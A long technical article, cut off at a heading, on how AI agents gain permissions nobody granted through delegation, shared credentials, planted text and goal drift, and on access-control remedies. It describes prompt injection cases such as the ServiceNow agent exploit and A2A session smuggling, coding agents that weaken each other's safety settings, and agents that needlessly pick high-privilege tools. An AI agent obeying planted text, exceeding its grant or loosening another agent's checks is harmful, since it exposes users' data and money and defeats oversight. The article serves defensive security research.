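# Privilege escalation through delegation and changing goals in AI agents, and context-dependent access control

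## How AI agents hold and pass on permissions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by operating other software, for example to search files, query databases, book travel or send email. It acts with permissions that a person or organization gives it. Access control is the branch of computer security that governs which programs may do what to which resources. *Privilege escalation* means gaining the use of authority that nobody granted.

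AI agents can escalate privileges without breaking into anything. An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent and pass along more permission than the work needs. Or its goal may change while its permissions stay the same. Sometimes an attacker causes the change by planting text where the agent will read it. An agent can also overstep without an attacker while pursuing what the user asked for, which is known as authorization drift. Context-dependent access control is a loose family of remedies in which the software guarding a resource decides whether to allow access based on the current task, what the agent has already done or who is asking, rather than on a fixed list as older software does.

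### Agents, tools and subagents

Anthropic, in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), defined agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text with the tool's name and the arguments filled in. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. The model then writes another call or stops. Because the model can affect the outside world only through this software, many proposals for controlling agents put an *enforcement point* there, meaning code outside the model that allows or blocks each action.

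An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits up a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called *subagents*. In Anthropic's research product, the orchestrator draws up a plan, starts several subagents at once and collects their findings. Each subagent works in its own context and gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its part. On an internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%, though it used much more computation. Given that gain, developers are unlikely to give up delegation to make permissions simpler.

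The orchestrator gives a subagent written instructions. Any limits in them are requests to a model, and no software enforces them. Permissions are passed on separately. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent that a developer defines inherits all but a short list of the main conversation's tools by default. It also inherits the permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's consent. Someone has to choose to restrict this access. Anthropic's documentation gives several ways to do so, and one built-in subagent, for searching code, has only read-only tools.

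### A report for Alice

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a small office example that contains most of the difficulties. A user asks an assistant to draft a report from approved records, have a subagent review it, and send the result to Alice, a contact at a partner organization. The assistant can write the draft on the company's own machines or through a hosted analysis service. Four steps need authorization: reading a record, disclosing its contents to the hosted service if it is used, sharing the draft with the reviewer, and sending the report to someone outside the company. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so a program that is allowed to read a document may still have no right to transmit it.

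At each step, a service checks a credential to decide whether to comply. A credential is a piece of data, such as a key or token, that represents someone's rights. Three standards largely determine how an agent gets one.

OAuth lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. After the user consents, an authorization server issues the program an access token, a short-lived string that the program presents with each request. The token's *scope* is the set of resources and operations it covers. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes a variant for agents in which each token works on only one server.

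The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a service offer its tools to agents through a server. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Authorization is optional in MCP. A remote server that uses it relies on OAuth, while a local one takes credentials from its environment, the settings that an operating system gives a program when it starts.

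The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes A2A as an open standard that lets agents from different makers discover one another's capabilities and manage shared tasks. Each agent publishes a card with its identity, abilities and means of authentication. However, the Agentic AI Foundation, which governs both A2A and MCP, stresses that an agent's tools, memory and plan stay hidden from the agent it is communicating with.

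A subagent that runs in the same program as its orchestrator often needs no credential of its own. In Claude Code, it can share the parent session's connection to a server, and a mail service reached through that connection uses the same account whichever agent wrote the message. A subagent at another company presents its own credential, so someone has to decide what that credential should allow. The *delegation chain* is the sequence from the user through the orchestrator to the agent that finally acts.

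### Permission, authority, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang distinguish permissions, authority, grants and approvals, which everyday speech conflates. All four concern *principals*, the people, agents and services in whose name a program requests an action. A *permission* is one allowed operation on one kind of resource, such as reading the sales records. *Authority* is everything a principal can access and bring about with its permissions. It can be much larger than the list of permissions suggests, because an agent that may read sales records and send email can also email the sales records. A *grant* is the part of the user's authority that the agent receives for a task, with conditions attached and within the organization's limits. An *approval* is explicit consent from the user or a designated reviewer to one sensitive action or to a larger grant.

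In the office example, the grant allows the assistant to read the approved records, show the draft to the reviewer and send the reviewed summary to Alice. If the company wants a person to check anything that leaves the company, that person's consent is an approval. The assistant can invoke a mail tool in its list, but the tool's presence there is neither a grant nor an approval and doesn't affect what the assistant may send.

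Suppose the system records this grant correctly but then issues a token whose scope is "send mail". The mail service checks that the token is genuine and delivers any message the assistant sends, whether to Alice or Bob. Each component has done its job, but the token omits the policy's limits on recipient and content, so the assistant has usable authority that the user never granted.

Information that the agent picks up during the task needs similar care. If the user asked for the report to go to "our contact at the partner" and a trusted company directory lists Alice's address for that contact, the agent can use it because the grant already covers sending her the report. If a retrieved document contains a request to copy Bob as well, complying would enlarge the grant, which requires approval from someone entitled to enlarge it. The system needs a record of where each text came from, called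 its *provenance*, to treat the two differently.

The request about Bob may be an innocent leftover or an attack. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because language models receive both instructions and data as text and have no formal way to tell them apart (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024).

### Least privilege and complete mediation

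Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, still set the standard for managing permissions. The first, *least privilege*, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. The second is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Reusing the result of an earlier check requires caution, because the authority may have changed since.

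Under least privilege, the subagent reviewing the report gets access to the draft but not to a mail account. Complete mediation requires an enforcement point to check the subagent's actions as well as the assistant's. It also means that if the user approved the report's release this morning but has since withdrawn that approval, the report cannot be released this afternoon.

Both principles are harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. Take least privilege. The assistant could draft the report locally from the approved records, or it could fetch a broader dataset and send it to the hosted service. Every permission in the hosted plan may be indispensable to that plan. An administrator who trims the permissions to exactly what the plan needs will still have allowed a disclosure that the task never required. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to start with the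 choice of plan. Write $\Pi_q(g)$ for the plans that reach goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ for the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ for the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

and, among the plans that qualify, weigh how much access and disclosure each involves. If it finds none, it can propose a specific enlargement of the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the user what to do. The formula is easy to write and hard to use, because somebody has to judge what counts as adequate quality, and because one plan may need sensitive local files where another needs an outside service, with no common scale for comparing them.

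Complete mediation is hard to apply when it is unclear what counts as an access. One tool call can have effects in several services, and a check on the call alone may miss them. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a sign that the design needs careful review.

### What the older models take for granted

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces how methods for deciding who gets which permission developed between 1975 and the first AI agents. Role-based access control, from the 1990s, attaches permissions to job functions, so that anyone who becomes an analyst, for example, may read sales records. Attribute-based control replaces the fixed role with a rule about the properties of the person, the resource and the circumstances. An analyst might then be able to read a record only from the office network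 and only if it concerns the analyst's own region. Usage control, or UCON, treats authorization as an ongoing process that lasts as long as the resource is in use. The relevant attributes can change during that time, the user may have obligations to fulfil, and the system can end the use midway.

UCON comes closest to what agents need, and Wei and Xiong call it the closest predecessor of their own model. But all three approaches assume that trusted code determines which requests will be made. A payroll program with the payroll clerk role makes the requests its programmers wrote into it, and a reviewer can list them by reading the code. An agent with the same role generates its requests as it runs, partly from text that strangers wrote.

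The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. Human clerks have always improvised within their roles, and nobody can list in advance every query an analyst will run on a database. But the analyst is accountable for those queries and is unlikely to mistake a sentence in a customer's letter for an order from the boss. Trusted code also never guaranteed as much as the assumption implies, as an incident with a compiler at a timesharing company showed in the 1970s.

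### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. To let the compiler write to that file, they gave it a "home files license", the right to write to files in its own directory.

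The company also kept its billing information in a file in SYSX. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people are entitled to write there. It could reject only the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The output code was correct until the staff added the license.

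According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the person who invoked it and the license, and could not state which one it was using for a particular write. This made it a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and when Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

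Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and authorize their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user could supply only a capability they already had, so they could not direct the output to the billing file.

An assistant with a user's mail credential is like the compiler, and the document containing the instruction to send Bob a copy is like the user who typed the wrong file name. Wei and Xiong call such an agent a deputy "whose judgment is generated", and point out that every subagent adds another deputy. An agent is also easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, which accepted outside input in one field meant for a file name, because an agent accepts it in anything it reads. Capabilities would keep the assistant from writing where the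 requester has no rights, but they would do less to keep an assistant with a legitimate capability to send mail from sending the wrong message.

### Measuring attacks and lost work

Blocking every tool call would stop prompt injection, but it would also stop the agent from completing legitimate tasks that need tools, so a test of a defence has to report two figures. *Attack success rate* is the share of test attacks that succeed. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and testers may measure it with or without an attack under way.

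AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an incoming email, and fixed code checks the environment afterwards to see whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler benchmark, which combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already made the correct first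 tool call, then gives it one simulated tool result containing the attacker's instruction and tests what it does next. For the 30 instructions that harm the user directly, such as unlocking the front door, the attack succeeds if the agent makes the harmful call. For the 32 that steal data, the agent must both retrieve the data and send them to the attacker. The main attack success rate excludes runs in which the agent produced no usable output.

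A low attack success rate can simply reflect a weak model. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggested that a model that often fails at the user's task will also often fail at the attacker's, even after the injection has redirected it. Both benchmarks also test a single agent with no subagent to delegate to.

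## How delegation gives agents permissions nobody granted

There are four ways delegation can give an agent permissions the user did not grant: through a shared credential, a request to a more powerful agent, a combination of permissions, or text whose origin has been lost.

### A subagent with its parent's credential

In the office example, the assistant has a subagent review the draft report. The subagent needs to read only that document. If the developer starts it with the assistant's credential, it can also read the underlying records, upload them to the hosted service and send mail in the user's name. The user granted the assistant those permissions for other steps of the task, and may not know that the subagent exists.

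*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which an agent that only has to summarize something inherits permission to change it. The paper attributes part of the problem to information lost at each handover. The orchestrator condenses the user's task into a partial description for the subagent, and the credential the subagent then presents to a service identifies the running software but not the user. The service at the end of the chain cannot check the request against what the user wanted, because it receives neither the user's identity nor the original task.

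The surplus permissions may never do any harm, but they matter once something else goes wrong. If the reviewer obeys an instruction planted in the draft, it can do anything the assistant is allowed to do, including things a reviewer doesn't need to do. The permissions can also remain in effect after the agent that passed them on has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that someone shuts down while its subagents keep running unseen.

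Giving each subagent its own account avoids the inheritance but can break the task, for example when the reviewer's account cannot open the user's private folder. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that inherits the user's full authority violates least privilege, while an agent confined to its own identity may be unable to finish the work. A developer who tries both will find that inheritance works, which may be one reason products such as Claude Code make it the default.

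### A request to a more powerful agent

Limiting an agent's credentials does little good if the agent can get others to act for it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) set up a household system with a search agent, which could search the web, and a smart-lock agent, which could unlock the front door. The search agent came from an untrusted third party and had no access to the lock, but when it messaged the lock agent to ask for the door to be unlocked, the lock agent complied. An honest search agent could cause the same failure by passing on text from a web page. Ji and colleagues reproduced the problem on two other multi-agent frameworks.

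This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, with a language model in place of the compiler. The lock agent was authorized to open the door, so its credential would have passed a check. No component checked whether the agent behind the request was also authorized to open it.

Smartphones had the same problem fifteen years earlier. Android gives each app its own permissions, which at the time users approved at installation, and lets apps send requests to one another. An app with a permission can therefore perform a privileged task for an app without it, a problem Felt, Wang and colleagues named in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). The Settings app, for example, was supposed to switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS on or off when it received a message that the user had pressed a button. But it accepted that message from any app, so an app without the necessary permissions could control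 all three.

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps and found that 320 of them (37%) both held sensitive permissions and had a component that other apps could call, which made them possible but unproven cases of re-delegation. Among the 16 core system apps, the researchers built working attacks on five, using 15 vulnerabilities, and they thought their search tool had probably missed others. They also explained that developers would not fix the problem on their own because the harm falls on the user and not on the app that acts as deputy.

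Agents are probably more exposed than those apps were. An Android developer had to make a component public before other apps could call it, and could require callers to hold a permission. An agent that accepts messages in ordinary language accepts requests for anything its tools can do, unless other software restricts those requests.

Felt and colleagues proposed IPC Inspection, which removes permissions from an app after it receives a message from an app that lacks them. It stopped every attack they had found, though they expected some apps would need to request more permissions to keep working. This drawback could be serious for agents. Under least privilege, it is sensible for an orchestrator with few permissions to send work to specialists with many. Strictly applied, IPC Inspection would disable those specialists unless the orchestrator also held all their permissions.

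### Permissions that add up

Suppose a company lets one agent read customer records but gives it no way to contact anyone outside. A second agent can email outsiders but cannot open the records. If the first agent sends the second a summary of the records and the second emails it to an outsider, customer data has left the company even though each agent did only what it was permitted to do.

*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) describes collusion, in which apps combine their permissions into a set the user never approved. In its main example, a research attack called Soundcomber, one app has permission to record audio and monitor calls, and another has permission to use the internet. Together they can capture a credit card number that the user speaks during a call and send it to an attacker. The apps can communicate through shared files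 or system settings instead of exchanging messages directly. Most defences at the time dealt only with confused deputies. Bugiel and colleagues argued that defending against collusion required the operating system to monitor communication between apps, because colluding apps cannot be trusted to enforce a policy on themselves.

Researchers regarded collusion between apps as theoretical for some years, until Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2016) found it in apps already in circulation, as they report in *Wild Android collusions*. The apps used a shared software library to coordinate a potentially harmful operation. *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration* (2018) reports that more than 5,000 Android packages contained this library. The same paper shows that banning communication between apps would be a poor answer because it would also block legitimate features,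 such as one Amazon advertises that lets users send a product from its shopping app to the Facebook app to post it.

Pooling does not give a group of agents any power that a single agent with all of their permissions would lack. Write $P_a$ for the permissions of agent $a$, and $R(X)$ for everything that a holder of the permissions $X$ can bring about. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) finds that for a group $C$ of agents,

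$$\mathrm{Reach}(C) = R\Big(\bigcup_{a \in C} P_a\Big),$$

as long as the conditions on each operation depend on the state of the system and not on who is acting. The trouble is in how organizations review agents. A reviewer who approves them one at a time looks at $R(P_a)$ for each. Neither the record reader's set nor the mailer's contains the outcome "a stranger has the customer records", but the set for the two together does.

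The equality fails when a condition depends on who acts. For example, if the agent that prepares a payment may not also release it, splitting the work between two agents adds a protection that one agent could not provide. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes collusion, which takes at least two agents, from a single agent holding two powers that its organization should have divided. Its definition of collusion also includes unintended cases, in which someone has connected the agents badly.

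*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in controlled experiments where individually acceptable contributions made a prohibited use possible when combined. The prohibited result went through in 86.0% of cases. When the system reviewed the combined product, the rate fell to zero, and the agents still delivered everything they were authorized to deliver. This is strong evidence for checking the combined product, at least where a system can see all the pieces in one place. Spending limits add up in a similar way, since two subagents that may each buy one item can together buy two.

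### Text that loses its source

In the earlier example, a document asked the assistant to send Bob a copy of the report. If the assistant delegates delivery to a subagent, it might condense what it has read into the instruction "send the reviewed summary to Alice and Bob". The subagent receives this as an ordinary instruction from the agent it works for. The wording doesn't show that the user gave permission to send the summary to Alice, while Bob's name came from a document that anyone could have written.

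Approvals can be misrepresented in the same way. Zhou and Zhang point out that a summary may mix factual observations with an approval, making it unclear which source supports each statement and what the person approved. For example, "The figures are correct and the report can go out" might combine a colleague's opinion of the figures with a manager's consent to an earlier version. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that all six coding agents they tested could mistake text from an untrusted source for the user's own wish after the text had been passed on.

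Better training against prompt injection may not solve this. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page, but the subagent sees only a task from its orchestrator, and its job is to carry out such tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that no agent accept another agent's output as proof of authorization.

### What counts as escalation

On a conventional computer, privilege escalation usually means exploiting a software bug to reach another user's files or gain an administrator's rights. Escalation through delegation needs no bug, so researchers have had to redefine the term, and they disagree about how. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that the term is used for two different things: getting a model to drop the refusals it learned in training, and getting an agent to misuse permissions it already has. Only the second is about access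 control, since a chatbot persuaded to give a rude answer has not gained access to anything.

Ji and colleagues offer the most explicit definition. For a user's request $q$, let $T_q$ be the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it. An action $\tau_a$ by agent $a$ is either a tool call or a message to another agent, including all its details. The agent escalates if

$$\tau_a \notin T_q.$$

The definition applies to both the unlocked door and the email to Bob. It also includes the details of each action, so it applies to cases that a definition based only on which tools the agent used would not cover. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, an agent made exactly the tool calls it had planned but gave the wrong person access to the front door, because a planted message had changed who would receive it.

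It is hard to know what belongs in $T_q$. Ji and colleagues say that the set comes from an oracle, an imagined source of right answers, and concede that it is often unknown in advance. Even an oracle might not solve the problem, because there may be no single minimal set. If the assistant can get a sales figure from either a spreadsheet or a database, neither lookup is strictly required. If $T_q$ includes only one lookup, an agent that uses the other has escalated its privileges. If it includes both, an agent can do both without exceeding the minimum, though one would have been enough. Exploration causes a similar problem. An agent that opens the wrong folder while looking for a file has taken an unnecessary action, which is privilege escalation under this definition.

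The definition also counts an action as escalation if the user has permitted it but the task does not need it. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them, so they do not examine how often agents take such actions on their own. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested agents with no attacker present. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also access email and files. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, so that the researchers could see whether the agent would try another low-privilege tool or switch to a high-privilege one.

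Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases while a suitable low-privilege one was still available. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the use of high-privilege tools much more common. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 cases, but in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models have since surpassed those in the test, so the rates are a poor guide to today's products. But they show that Ji and colleagues' assumption does not hold in general.

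Whether those agents escalated their privileges depends on the definition. All six tools were authorized, so if escalation means exceeding the grant, none of the agents did. This narrower definition follows from Zhou and Zhang's account of grants. They write $[\![P]\!]$ for the effects that an approved policy $P$ allows, and $\alpha$ for a mapping that describes real effects in the policy's terms. An effect $e$ then exceeds the grant if

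$$\alpha(e) \notin [\![P]\!].$$

Software can check this without an oracle when the policy and the tool descriptions are precise enough. The policy is the weak point. If the grant is only "send mail", it covers an email to Bob, and the definition gives the wrong answer for the same reason the mail service did.

The grant-based definition differs from Ji and colleagues' definition in more than strictness. Suppose a house guest with no right to open the front door asks the home's agent to open it. On a literal reading of Ji and colleagues' formula, this is not escalation, because opening the door is the action the request requires. Under the grant-based definition it is escalation, because the guest has no permission to open the door.

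*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a third definition, *semantic privilege escalation*, for a sequence of calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. This definition fits the case in which customer records leaked through two agents, which a check on one call at a time would miss. But the intended scope must be written down as carefully as a grant. If the grant already covers combined effects, the third definition adds little to the second.

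For enforcement, exceeding the grant is the more useful definition, because a program can compare an action with a written grant but not with an oracle's answer. Needless use of a powerful tool still breaches least privilege and is worth measuring separately. Any definition based only on actions misses unused authority. The reviewer with the assistant's mail credential may never send a message, yet it has authority that the user did not give it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluators to examine the unauthorized effects that a system leaves possible as well as what the agent did.

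### Cases in real products

In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, disclosed a problem with the Now Assist agents of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle IT requests. Its researcher Aaron Costello set up a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. Text in one of this user's tickets redirected an agent working for an administrator. The agent recruited a more powerful agent, and the contents of a protected ticket ended up where the low-privileged user could read them. In other tests the agents gave a user the administrator role or sent records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

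Every action lay within the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents by default run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. But the actions exceeded the authority of the person who wrote the ticket, and they went beyond the administrator's request to have a ticket processed. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed in a sense, telling The Hacker News, in *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default settings, which put agents in the same team and let them discover one another. Customers who want separate teams, or a person to supervise powerful tools, have to configure this themselves.

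Coding agents have a different weakness, because the files they edit can include the settings that control them. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that an agent could loosen its own restrictions, and vendors began to require the user's permission for such changes. In September 2025, he reported in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, on the blog Embrace The Red, that GitHub Copilot could still change Claude Code's settings when a developer used both on the same project. The developer had authorized Copilot only to edit the project, but Copilot could also decide what Claude Code may do without asking the user. Willison (2025) observed that running several agents together brought back a vulnerability that vendors had fixed for each agent alone. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, judged the issue not severe enough to fix immediately.

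Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the same vulnerability in another pair of products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent now generally refused to weaken its own security settings or was prevented by its sandbox, which limits the files it can change, but each would weaken the other's settings. Both products let an administrator keep security settings outside the project, where the agents cannot override them, but neither stored them there by default. These cases are more serious than a single misused permission because the changed settings remain in force the next time the developer starts the agent.

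On 31 October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, described what it calls agent session smuggling. In one test, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the question to a research agent run by someone else over the A2A protocol. The research agent had no right to trade on the user's behalf, but during the exchange it got the assistant to buy ten shares. In a second test, it got the assistant to reveal its earlier conversation with the user. In an ordinary chat interface, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

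Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A, so its disclosure led to advice for developers rather than a protocol fix. The main recommendation was that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence. Unit 42 considered the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, and had not seen real attackers use the technique.

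## What happens when an agent's goal changes during a task

If an agent's goal changes during a task but its permissions stay the same, it can use access the user granted for one purpose to pursue another. The agent can misuse its authority this way without delegating work or gaining new permissions.

### How goals change

While the assistant is drafting a report from approved records to send to Alice, the user may revise the request and ask for a one-page summary instead. The assistant may refine the request, for example by working out that a sales report needs last year's figures for comparison and finding them in the approved records. It may drift from the request, for example by booking a meeting with Alice to discuss the report when nobody asked for one. An outsider may substitute a different goal through prompt injection, as with the planted instruction to copy Bob. A goal may also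 persist after its task ends. For example, the assistant might save a note that Alice should have the latest figures, find it a month later during unrelated work, and send her an update. Similarly, a subagent may keep working on a plan that its orchestrator has dropped.

Only the user's revision of the goal should change what the assistant may do. The mail service can't detect where a change came from, because a message to Alice arrives with the same valid credential whether the user, the assistant or a month-old note prompted it.

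Suppose the user writes halfway through, "Don't send it to Alice yet. First check the figures against the returns ledger." Permissions fixed at the start are now too broad, because they still let the assistant email Alice, and too narrow, because they don't let it open the returns ledger. Giving the assistant access to every ledger at the start would let it check the figures, but would make its permissions even broader. Deriving the permissions from the task would help only if the system derived them again after the user's message.

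### Judging an action by its context

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that software cannot recognize a violation from the action alone, because the same action may be proper or improper depending on who asked for it and why. A follow-up paper by most of the same researchers, *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), supports this with a review of two benchmarks. One of the researchers examined all 45 attacker tasks in AgentDojo and in WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, and for each thought of an ordinary situation in which a user might want the same thing done. In WASP, for example, adding an outsider to a software project as an owner is an attack, but a company might do that to bring in a new technical lead.

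The March paper therefore judges each action against an *execution context*. In simplified notation, the context at step $t$ is

$$C_t = (p,\ h_{t-1},\ m_t,\ e_t,\ U_t,\ G).$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $h_{t-1}$ is the record of what the agent has done and observed so far, $m_t$ is its memory, and $e_t$ is the state of the outside systems it works with. $U_t$ is the set of users and system processes authenticated at that moment. $G$ is a graph showing which sources, such as people, tools and files, may access or influence which others.

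An action is secure if it has four properties. *Task alignment* means the agent is allowed to pursue the objective and its conduct so far serves that objective. *Action alignment* means the next action also serves the objective. *Source authorization* means the instructions behind the action come from someone entitled to give them. *Data isolation* means information flows only where the graph permits. A cooking assistant that mentions one user's grocery budget to another user violates data isolation, even if the other three properties hold.

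To state these properties exactly, Siu and colleagues use five oracle functions, similar to the oracle behind Ji and colleagues' minimal set of actions. $H_p$ extracts the objective $o$ from the prompt. $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the agent's conduct so far serves that objective, and $H_a$ does the same for a single action. $I$ picks out the set $X$ of inputs that functioned as instructions for the action, and $\mathcal{L}$ traces any piece of information to its sources. Write $\mathbf{O}$ for the permitted objectives, $y$ for the data that the action sends, $Z$ for its destinations and $\mathbf{R}$ for the permissions in the graph. An action $a_t$ is then secure in the context $C_t$ if and only if all four of these conditions hold:

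$$
\begin{aligned}
& H_{Tr}(h_{t-1}, o) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ o \in \mathbf{O}; \\
& H_a(a_t, h_{t-1}, o) = 1; \\
& s \in U_t \ \text{ or }\ H_a(a_t, h_{t-1}, o) = 1, \ \text{ for every } x \in X \text{ and } s \in \mathcal{L}(x); \\
& (s, z) \in \mathbf{R}, \ \text{ for every } s \in \mathcal{L}(y) \text{ and } z \in Z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The four lines correspond to the four properties in order. The third line contains an exception for a user who tells the agent to follow a recipe from a website. The website is not an authenticated source, but its instruction to bake at a certain temperature is acceptable because baking serves the objective.

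The exception is too broad. The second line already requires every action to serve the objective, and any action that does so also satisfies the third line, so the source check never blocks anything. This conflicts with one of the paper's examples, in which a recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues count obeying it as a violation, but the formula allows the purchase because buying the ingredients with that card serves the objective. In the July paper, Siu and colleagues treat acting on a command from an unauthorized source as a violation in itself. That rules out using the payment card, but following the recipe's baking temperature then needs another justification, such as reading the user's request as permission to follow the recipe.

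The formula also doesn't account for users changing their minds. It takes the objective from the prompt that started the task, so an agent that followed the new instruction about the returns ledger could appear to have strayed from its objective. The July version corrects this by allowing the objective to change with explicit approval from an authenticated source.

### Refinement and drift

Almost any task requires an agent to set goals the user never mentioned. The cooking assistant, asked to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients, searches a database, checks the pantry and fills a shopping cart. Siu and colleagues count these steps as refinement because they serve the user's request. If the assistant also adds a skillet because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, it has drifted, since the user authorized it to buy only ingredients. Similarly, an agent debugging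 a login problem can update a related security library as a refinement, but speeding up unrelated database queries would be drift.

Drift can be hard to distinguish from *capability misuse*, even in simple cases. In one of the July paper's examples, a shopping agent with a weekly grocery budget orders an expensive blender. This looks much like the skillet example, but Siu and colleagues classify it as capability misuse because the objective is intact and only a single action is wrong. They would call it drift only if the agent had abandoned the groceries for general shopping. An enforcement point should block the purchase in both cases, so the distinction matters more for what happens afterwards. An agent that made one stray purchase can still finish the grocery shopping, while an agent with a new goal will probably try another way to reach it.

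A deeper problem is that the March paper uses three different tests for whether an action "serves" an objective: whether it contributes to the objective, is necessary for it, or is authorized by it. By definition, $H_a$ returns 1 if the action contributes to the objective. But one of the paper's violations is an assistant that checks the user's medical records for dietary restrictions before suggesting recipes, which would contribute to a good suggestion. Siu and colleagues reject this action because suggesting recipes does not require medical data. They also reject secretly recording conversations in the kitchen, because the request does not authorize recording. If "serves" means "is authorized by", the check is circular, since it assumes the authorization it is supposed to determine. Zhou and Zhang's grant-based definition avoids this problem if the grant is precise.

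### Why nobody can build the oracles exactly

Siu and colleagues offer the oracle functions as a specification, and say that existing defences only approximate them. To implement $I$, a developer would have to trace cause and effect inside the model to establish which text led to an action. Current methods, such as measuring which words the model attended to, give coarse answers. There may be no yes-or-no answer, because several passages can each influence an action a little. Asking the model which instruction it followed is also unreliable, because it may construct a plausible reason afterwards.

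Tracing sources with $\mathcal{L}$ has a similar problem. Ordinary software can label a document when it arrives, but once a model has combined several documents into a summary, nobody has a reliable way to tell which labels apply to each phrase.

The remaining functions require judgments about meaning. A second language model can make them, but it may be inconsistent, and an attacker may be able to mislead it too. $H_{Tr}$ examines the agent's conduct only up to the previous step, so it can detect drift only after the first drifting action, and $H_a$ has to detect that action. Some harm also comes from steps that each look harmless. In an example from the March paper, an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens the folder to everyone.

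The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not specify how the execution context should pass to a subagent.

### Testing for drift without an attacker

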